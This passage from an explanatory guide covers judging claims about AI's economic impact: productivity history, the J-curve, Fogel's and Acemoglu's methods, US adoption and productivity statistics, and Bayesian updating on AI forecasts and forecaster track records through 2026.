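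Suppose that count does fall by 40 deaths, but similar hospitals without the software had 25 fewer deaths over the same months, perhaps because the flu season was mild. That leaves about 15 fewer deaths, which might be due to something else the group did that year. Managers who buy sepsis software often retrain the nurses and rewrite the treatment rules in the same month, and those steps alone might have saved those 15 lives. Installing the software in some hospitals six months after the retraining would separate the two effects.

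A year or two of data may be enough for sepsis, since patients die or recover quickly. Finding out whether an AI tutor raises pupils' earnings would take more than a decade, and exam results would have to serve as a surrogate until then. A company that announces higher earnings after one school year can only be reporting a forecast.

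## Judging whether a technology is changing the whole economy

Economists have to estimate what the economy would have done without a technology, using history and some fairly simple arithmetic. A hospital group can compare its deaths with those at similar hospitals that didn't buy the same software, but there is no otherwise identical United States without AI to use as a comparison.

### The dynamo and the computer

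In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. His remark gave the "productivity paradox" its name, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to a 1990 paper by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. David tried to explain the paradox in that paper, and he thought the same thing had happened earlier with electricity.

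Inventors had working light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* cites David's figures showing that, at the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electricity's economic results would have seemed disappointing in 1900.

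Electricity took decades to raise productivity mostly because factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of it. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts on several floors, all at the same speed. The first owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained almost nothing. *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* describes a better design, with a small motor on every machine. Owners could then do without the heavy shafts, put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order in which the work was done. But this required a new factory, and few owners would build one while the old one still made money. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years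 after the First World War, about four decades after the light bulb.

Some economists objected that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David later published more evidence in reply. Solow's remark was accurate in 1987, but by 1997 the effect of computers was showing up in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 3% a year over the next decade, before slowing again.

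Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more widely in 2010, using 15 technologies and 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. The average includes many poor countries, and like the hype cycle it covers only technologies that succeeded, so it can't show that a slow technology will catch on. AI has an advantage over the dynamo because an office can start using it without moving to a new building, but reorganising the work may take just as long.

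### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned David's story into a general model in 2021. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm buys an AI system and takes ten people off production for a year to redesign the work around it. Output falls to 90 for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The firm has also made something valuable, a better way of working, but its accountants record that as a cost. The next year all 100 employees are back in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the firm produces only 15% more than when it started. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

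If many firms do this at once, national statistics first understate the technology's benefit and later exaggerate its growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the American figures for such hidden investment in computers and software. They estimated that total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, was 15.9% higher in 2017 than in the official measure, according to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026).

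AI shows some sign of a J-curve too. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data in which most factories that adopted AI early had disruption at first and improvements a few years later. It argues that AI-assisted programming is at the bottom of its own J-curve, because firms have bought the tools but not yet built the habits of specifying and checking work that the tools require.

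That may be right, but people can misuse the J-curve in the same way as the Trough of Disillusionment. A firm whose productivity has fallen since it bought AI might be investing in a better way of working, or it might have bought something useless. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* calls the J-curve a "definitive answer" to the question of where AI's returns are, which is that they are still coming. It also allows delays of 20 to 30 years for major technologies, so nobody could show that it was wrong before the 2040s. The J-curve is more useful when it gives a prediction that could fail sooner. If the dip really is investment, firms that started early and finished reorganising should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that have only bought the software.

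### Fogel's railways

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel challenged the common assumption that railways had made the modern American economy by asking how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without them. He pointed out that farmers would have sent their grain by river, canal and wagon instead, so the railways' contribution was only the extra cost of doing that, which he called the "social saving".

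Fogel first compared freight charges for farm goods shipped between regions and found that boats were $38 million a year cheaper than railroads. He then added the costs that those charges did not include.

| Extra cost of shipping the same goods by water in 1890 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −38 |
| Cargo lost or damaged | 6 |
| Moving goods between boats and other transport | 16 |
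| Extra wagon journeys | 23 |
| Slow journeys and frozen canals, which meant holding larger stocks | 48 |
| Canal costs that taxpayers covered | 18 |
| Total | 73 |

The total came to 0.6% of national output. Including farm goods that travelled within regions raised it to less than 3%. That is a real gain, but it equals about a year of economic growth.

Social saving leaves out anything that exists only because transport was cheap. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated that without railways American productivity would have been about a quarter lower, largely because railways helped manufacturers in places that had been producing too little. Careful economists still disagree by a factor of about ten about the effect of a technology more than a century old, so no one should expect them to agree on a figure for AI in 2026.

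Fogel's question is still the right one to ask about any large number in an announcement. Suppose a company's AI answers a million customer questions a year at £1 each, and the company announces a saving of £4 million by comparing this with the £5 a call-centre worker costs per question. But the company's old web page used to answer 40% of those questions for 10p each. The average cost was therefore £3.04 a question, so the AI saves about £2 million, roughly half the advertised figure.

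### Acemoglu's task method

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used a different method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in 2024. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's gain in productivity is roughly

share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks,

where a task's share is its share of the economy's costs. This is a version of a result called Hulten's theorem. The logic is that of a household budget. If food takes up 10% of your spending and gets 20% cheaper, you can buy everything you bought before for 2% less.

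Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. A study of computer vision suggested that automating such tasks would be profitable in 23% of cases within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI cut labour costs by an average of 27% in two experiments, one with customer support agents and one with people doing writing tasks. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 14.4%. The productivity gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years. Firms would also invest more, and MIT Sloan puts the resulting rise in GDP at about 1%, compared with the 7% that Goldman Sachs had predicted.

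Both of Acemoglu's inputs now look dated. The computer vision study estimated the cost of systems that a firm had to build for itself, whereas firms can now rent a general model and give it instructions. The share would be 10% if half of the affected tasks were worth handing over to AI, and 20% if coding agents and their successors have also doubled the range of tasks that AI can affect, though both shares are guesses.

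There is better evidence on savings per task, at least in programming. Finished work rose by at most 12% among the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, a labour saving of at most 11%. Output rose to 1.5 times its earlier level at the enthusiastic company that He and colleagues studied, a saving of 33%. Skilled developers working on new codebases could plausibly produce up to 2.5 times as much as before, which would be a saving of 60%.

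| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Labour saving | Total cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| More tasks, savings as in Chen and Stratton's firms, at most | 10% | 11% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| More tasks, savings as at He and colleagues' company | 10% | 33% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Twice as many tasks again, savings of the best-placed developers | 20% | 60% | 32% | 6.4% |

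With 2026 evidence, the answer could be slightly lower than Acemoglu's or ten times as high. The last row is generous because it gives every affected occupation the savings that expert programmers get on the work best suited to AI, and computers can't check a sales meeting the way they can test code. The third row seems the fairest guess of the four for current AI systems. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework, added a timeline based on how quickly comparable technologies had spread, and reached a similar figure of 1.5% by 2035.

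The task method also puts an upper limit on some claims. If programmers' pay makes up 1.5% of the economy's costs, then even if AI solved coding completely and did all of their work for free, the direct result would be a one-time gain of 1.5%. A larger effect would have to come from software that nobody would otherwise have written.

Critics think Acemoglu went wrong here. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists four ways AI could raise productivity, and Acemoglu's figure draws on only two, automating tasks and helping people do the rest. It gives almost no weight to machines getting better at tasks they already do, or to new tasks and products, though both have mattered enormously in the past. A task-method estimate made in 1900 would have valued the electric motor as a cheaper steam engine and missed the gains from redesigning factories around it. The method is best read as an estimate of AI's effect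 on the economy as it is now organised.

### How many American firms use AI?

In late 2026 you can find figures for AI adoption anywhere from a quarter of American firms to nearly nine in ten.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25.0%, to 1 November 2026 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same, but a firm with 1,000 staff counts 100 times as much as one with ten | 32%, winter 2025–26 (18% unweighted) |
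| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | About 41%, late 2025 |
| Ramp | Customers of a company-spending platform who paid for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | Firms whose executives report using AI, weighted by headcount | About 78%, late 2025 |
| McKinsey | Respondents, in 97 countries, whose organisation regularly uses AI somewhere | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

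Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the Census series, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, supplies the weighted figure. The workers' survey and the Atlanta Fed's figure come from a Federal Reserve note (2026). Brown (2026), in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*, explains the differences by who is counted. In the Census survey, a ten-person landscaping company counts as much as a bank with 40,000 staff. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, if one executive reports some use, every employee at the company is counted. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares the Ramp and McKinsey figures and warns that paying for AI doesn't show that a company actively uses it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that Ramp's figure also leaves out free tools and AI inside other software. All of these figures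 could be correct, but they measure different things and aren't interchangeable.

Changes in a single series are more informative, provided the question stays the same, but the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. Until November 2025 it asked firms about AI used in "producing goods or services". The share reporting use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. When the bureau asked about "any of its business functions" instead, the share immediately rose to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. Reported use hardly changed, from 24.6% in the last survey before the change to 24.2% in the next. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now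 don't know whether they use it, more than before, but nobody has shown that the new name is the reason.

Small dips in the series have already misled people, including The Economist, whose 2024 article rested partly on one. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls another, in a September 2025 chart where large firms' use seemed to be falling from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, large firms' use rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

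Firms predict their own use of AI quite well. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of firms in the winter and spring of 2026 expected to be using AI within six months, and 24.6% were using it by early October. Firms are worse at predicting what AI will do for them. According to TechInformed's summary, a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

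Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, a modest gain but more than twice Acemoglu's upper estimate for ten years.

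### Output per hour, and why it is slow to give an answer

Output per hour is the best single measure to check for gains from using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and later raised the estimate to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

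An enthusiast can credit AI with almost a whole percentage point of growth by comparing 2.4% with the 1.5% of the 2010s, while a sceptic can find almost no effect by comparing it with the average since 1947. Most of the recovery since 2019 also happened before many firms were using AI. We can't tell from the data which baseline is right, because that depends on what growth would have been without AI.

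Quarterly figures are a worse guide. Quartz (2026) reported that growth was 0.3% at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026 and 4.9% in the third. The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%, and a month of better data raised that estimate by more than AI could plausibly have added to growth in a year.

A technology's effect on national productivity can take years to detect. Suppose that yearly productivity growth typically strays about 1.2 points from its average for reasons unrelated to AI. To be reasonably sure that the average has risen by *d* points, we need about (2 × 1.2 / *d*)² years of data. That is one or two years for a rise of 2 points, about six years for a rise of 1 point, and 23 years for a rise of half a point. The 1.8% gain in the table above, spread over ten years, would never show up in the national total. A technology can therefore be well worth having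 even if its effect can't be detected in national productivity growth, the figure people most often cite against it.

### Growth, jobs and layoffs

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November, partly because of business investment in AI. A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anybody benefits from it afterwards, so this growth doesn't show that AI's benefits have arrived. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion and imports, which are subtracted from GDP, rise by $6 billion. GDP is then $4 billion higher that year, even if the company never switches the computers on.

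The four biggest spenders planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, compared with the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware reported for 2025. The increase equals about 1% of the American economy, although some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI. If companies stopped building data centres, growth would immediately lose that support, but any gains from using the existing ones would continue.

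Selling AI equipment can also raise output per hour, since a company that designs popular chips earns a great deal per employee. Productivity in non-financial corporations rose 5.0% over the year and their profits per unit of output rose 18.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A boom in selling expensive equipment could produce this pattern, but so could widespread savings from AI that firms kept as profit. Productivity gains among firms that only buy AI would be better evidence that it is useful. Manufacturing, for example, hasn't had such gains so far, with output per hour down 0.1% over the year.

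Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Unemployment was 4.0% in November and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, HRD America reported. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune. American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about 70 million over that period, so the AI layoffs are about 0.3% of the total. The count may overstate AI's effect, because companies choose which cause to report and adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. But it also leaves out vacancies that firms decided not to fill. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the trend, so building AI may have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

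The Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment over six months. Tabarrok reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were much the same two years earlier. Firms could be wrong about this, as programmers were about their own speed, but they would find it hard to overlook mass replacement of their staff.

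### Why revenue and share prices are poor evidence

AI companies' revenue, which people often cite as proof that customers benefit, measures what customers pay, and they may gain more or less than that. A firm that buys 5,000 subscriptions because its competitors did adds as much to AI revenue as a firm that buys 5,000 and uses them all day. Benaich notes that only 37% of respondents in McKinsey's survey credited AI with any positive effect on operating profit.

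Revenue can also greatly understate a technology's benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, because competition passed the rest on to customers. If the price of AI halves and people use twice as much of it, revenue stays the same while the benefit grows. Lasting revenue growth from customers who renew shows that they find the product worth its price, which is evidence that users gain something but not of how much.

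Share prices are an even less direct measure of economic change, because they reflect guesses about future profits. A technology can transform an economy while its makers earn little, as investors in Victorian railways learned. Investors can also misjudge the near future. AI companies' shares fell in the summer of 2024, but the proportion of American firms using AI roughly doubled over the next year or so.

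### Three views of how fast the effects will come

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In their example, clinical trials take years even if AI designs drugs much faster, so the useful question is how to make testing faster without making it less safe. Their position develops Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". The best evidence for their position is David's history of the dynamo.

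Others expect AI to speed up AI research, with each better AI helping to produce the next one sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was persuaded of this in November 2026, largely by AI's progress in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. On this view, the dynamo is a bad guide to AI because a dynamo could not redesign the factory. An AI that could do any expert's job might run new companies built around it, without waiting for old ones to reorganise.

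Kapoor and colleagues test for this possibility by having AI agents attempt open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. The disagreement between the two views depends mainly on whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to research that computers can't check. It also depends on computing power. By the formula behind Kwa's estimates, ten times as much research labour with the same computers makes research about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as fast, so a shortage of chips could slow the feedback considerably.

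The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that such an acceleration would make AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. His was the slower forecast in the debate, but it is still very fast by historical standards. Factories took about 40 years to make good use of the electric motor, and 2040 is 18 years after the launch of ChatGPT.

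All three views are compatible with the 2026 figures, since none implies that output per hour should already be growing unusually fast. Their predictions for later years differ. None of these people has agreed to the tests below, but each test follows from what they have said.

| View | What would count against it | By |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions set the pace | US output per hour has grown by more than 4% a year on average since 2026 | End of 2030 |
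| AI research speeds itself up | Independent assessors find the leading companies improving their models less than three times as fast as before AI | End of 2028 |
| Full automation around 2040 | About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 still have jobs, as now, and output per hour is growing by less than 3% a year | End of 2035 |

The 4% is well above the pace of the computer boom after 1995, when institutions were slowly catching up with a technology. Averaging over four years smooths out most of the noise. The threshold of three for AI research allows for a shortage of computing power. If AI matched the best researchers, companies could run many copies, and even a tenfold increase in research labour should speed up the research by 3.5 times. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was just under two. AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 would also count against Erdil's view, but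 would not refute it, because Erdil gave that outcome a one-in-five chance.

The first two views could both pass their tests. In 2028, AI companies might be improving their models five times as fast while hospitals, courts and most offices still worked much as they do now. Patel would then have been right about the research, and Kapoor and colleagues about the economy. Output per hour would still be the figure to use for judging whether AI was changing the whole economy.

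## Putting a probability on the claim and revising it

Ege Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will beat every human expert before 2029 is more useful than saying "it could happen". He can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to raise or lower it when new evidence arrives, and in 2029 people can check how well he did.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance of being true for every four of being false. The rule is

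new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The leak detector from the first section is a good check on this method. Of the town's 10,000 junctions, 100 leaked, so the odds that any one of them leaked were 1 to 99. The device flagged 80% of the leaking junctions and 2% of the intact ones, so the likelihood ratio was 40. After an alarm, the odds were 40 to 99, a probability of 29%, which matches the share of the crew's holes that uncovered a leak.

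Most people judge an announcement only by how well the evidence fits the claim. They forget to ask how often the same evidence appears when the claim is false, which is best estimated by counting past cases. If employees posted that a model had solved an open mathematical problem at 3 of 30 launches where the model had solved none, such posts appear 10% of the time when the claim is false. It is easy to count the share of past posts that were true instead, but that share already includes the base rate, so multiplying it by the starting odds counts the base rate twice.

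### Two posts about old problems

Two hypothetical companies each release a model. Before either company announces anything, a reader gives each model, say, a 5% chance of having solved a famous old problem. An employee of the first company then claims on social media that its model has solved the problem, but gives no proof. The second company publishes a proof that Lean accepts, using a statement of the problem that outsiders wrote long before.

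| | Post with no proof | Post with a computer-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| Chance of such a post if the claim is true | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of such a post if the claim is false | 10% | 0.01% |
| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 3,000 |
| New odds | 6 to 19 (24%) | 3,000 to 19 (99.4%) |

Computer-checked proofs are the rarer kind of post even when the claim is true, because they take extra work to write. But they are much stronger evidence, because they hardly ever appear when the claim is false. That would take a bug shared by several independent checkers, or a mistake in the statement that everybody had missed. The 0.01% is a guess, but a reader who thinks these failures are ten times as likely still ends with a 94% probability that the claim is true.

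The starting odds matter a lot for the first post but very little for the second. A sceptic who began at 0.5% and an enthusiast who began at 50% would be at 3% and 86% after the bare first post. After the second, with its checked proof, both would be above 93%.

The reader revises the probability in the same way when later evidence arrives. Suppose the mathematician who keeps the list of open problems replies that the "solution" is an old paper, as happened with the ten Erdős problems. If such a reply has a 1% chance when the claim is true and a 40% chance when it is false, the reader divides the odds by 40, and the probability falls from 24% to less than 1%.

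### Forecasters who expected too little

The same rule also counts against people who start too low or refuse to move, as some very good forecasters have done with AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments on world politics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of 172 questions. These are the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to do.

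| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. But they were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air that year was 32 times too high. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

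The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* summarised a 2023 survey in which AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that a survey a year later gave an even later date. Other forecasters used stricter tests.

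| Who made the forecast | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI solves a problem of this kind | About 2050 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind | About 2054 |
| Experts and superforecasters on a panel, 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help, and the Clay institute accepts the solution | About 20% by 2030 |
| 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus | AI solves one on its own, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the solution | December 2035 |

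OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*), and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The surveyed researchers were wrong by more than twenty years. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

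Under the exact terms of their questions, the forecasts in the last two rows aren't wrong yet. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI working independently, and Alpöge guided Claude. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster, explains the panel's question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding its prize, and took seven in the only case so far, so Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. He answered the question he was asked and will almost certainly be right about 2027, but anyone who took his 2% as the chance that AI would soon be able to solve a Millennium Problem was badly misled.

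Mayland's 40% was twice the panel's median largely because Demis Hassabis had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one first, about twenty months after his remark. Todd thinks that only AI company leaders were too optimistic in this period, and only slightly, with what they promised in six months tending to arrive in six to 18.

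People who follow AI closely have also erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The group's median forecast was almost exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%), too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%) and far too low for the yearly revenue rate of three AI companies ($16 billion, against $30.4 billion). In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

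Todd also grades his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. One reason he gives for the error applies to anyone who forecasts a benchmark. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, and would have expected a score of 10% to rise only to 12%. The steps are similar in terms of odds, which roughly double in both cases. But Todd was right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, so his error about capabilities was no reason to raise every forecast about AI.

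Forecasters can also notice when they are revising too cautiously. If they expect to revise a forecast in a particular direction, they should do it now, because a forecast should already reflect what they expect to learn. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that successive surveys of experts have moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, but the surveys asked different people each time, so they aren't a clean test of whether forecasters are too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a cleaner test because it asked the same 264 people, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts moved up by 0.2 points and superforecasters by 0.39, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. In the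 same round, the experts and superforecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

### The AI effect

Another way to underrate AI is to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which people call the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it in 2004 as a pattern that had recurred throughout AI research. Someone who thought in 1990 that only real intelligence could win at chess, and in 1998 that chess was just calculation, has thrown away evidence. If they keep doing this, with translation and then with mathematics, no result can change their mind.

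A good reply is that some of these tests were poor measures from the start. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, convinced many early users that it understood them, although it only processed their text in simple ways. So holding a short conversation was never good evidence of understanding. Chess skill is informative about a person because it usually comes with other abilities, such as reading and planning, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for chess was always close to 1, and people were wrong to think it was high.

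The timing of the objection helps tell the two apart. Somebody who said in 1990 that a chess program beating the world champion would prove little was judging the test, while somebody who first said so after Kasparov lost was probably protecting a conclusion. People also learn from seeing how a machine passes, so a late objection can be sound, but anyone who makes one should trust their other tests less too.

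The philosopher Toby Ord made an objection of this kind in 2026, quoted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel 2026). He sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this also means AI solved a Millennium problem *without* those abilities. Mathematicians have long valued good questions and theories above individual proofs, so Ord didn't invent his distinction to dismiss this result. But it bears on whether AI can replace mathematicians, and hardly at all on whether AI can settle hard, well-defined problems, which it has now done. Those who share Ord's doubt could say today what would remove it, such as a concept that an AI introduced on its own and that mathematicians at several universities were using in their papers two years later.

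### Rules that guard against both errors

Writing the test down beforehand is the best protection against the AI effect and works equally well against hype. Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* set out which results would be real news and which would only generate excitement. A reader who does the same in two lines before a product launch is less likely to lower the standard after seeing a good video or raise it out of stubbornness.

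Every piece of evidence also needs the date when somebody ran the test, since publication may come a year later. In June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model had scored 6 out of 10 on unpublished research problems. The report was accurate, but it was out of date by early October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 100 open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected the first responses from mathematicians. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

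Letting evidence expire means removing its effect from the odds. If the June result had led somebody to halve their odds on a claim about AI and mathematics, from 1 to 2 to 1 to 4, they should return to 1 to 2 once that result expires, before adding anything new. Evidence that AI *can't* do something usually expires faster than evidence that it can, because new models may gain abilities but seldom lose them. METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down, has expired as a guide to today's tools, though it is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

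Comparisons between AI models and people can also go out of date because the human scores are old. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the models compared with them kept improving. Good Judgment makes its money from superforecasters, but the objection is sound. Live contests avoid this problem because people and models answer the same questions at the same time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in one such public forecasting tournament in August.

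Evidence from a single source should count once. The post with no proof left the reader at 24%, and three newspapers now cover it. If the journalists had only read the post, they would have written the same stories whether or not it was true, so each story has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should still be at 24%. Giving each story a ratio of 3 would wrongly raise the odds to 162 to 19, or about 90%. The four underestimates in the 2022 tournament also mostly had one cause, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they amount to little more than one surprise.

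It also helps to decide what to do at 20% as well as at 90%. For example, a university mathematics department might be considering the claim that AI will prove most well-defined research problems within five years. For £50,000 it could buy good AI tools and give every new doctoral student some practice in posing problems. If the claim is true and this would save students wasted effort worth £500,000 more than it costs, the threshold from the first section is about 9%. Rebuilding the whole doctorate might cost £2 million and save £1 million more than that if the claim is true, which makes sense only above 67%. The department should therefore take just the cheaper step now whether it puts the probability at 20% or 50%, so its members don't need to agree on which is right.

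Forecasters who disagree about probabilities can still agree about what to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the rapid scenario, debated Erdil and put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that both thought either forecaster's figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

### Patel's change of mind

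Dwarkesh Patel's essay of 13 November 2026 is an example of a useful revision. He says that he used to think superintelligence was probably at least the better part of a decade away, that he now expects it by 2030, and what evidence changed his mind.

Some of that evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The first two figures would look much the same if researchers were enthusiastic but no faster, so their likelihood ratios are modest. METR's finding is better evidence because outsiders measured it. All three reflect the spread of agents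 inside AI companies, so they shouldn't count as three separate reasons.

Mathematics changed Patel's estimate more. He argues that companies want AI research to find methods that make models smarter or cheaper to train, and that they can see whether a method works without a theory of it. If he is right, AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect distant ideas that solved the open problems. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A friend of his who works in AI believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier from ideas they already had.

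Patel's argument is good but has one weakness. Lean can check a proof with little compute, but testing a training method at full scale can take thousands of chips for weeks, so AI can't make 3,000 attempts and keep the one that works. The argument is strongest for improvements that researchers can test on a small scale.

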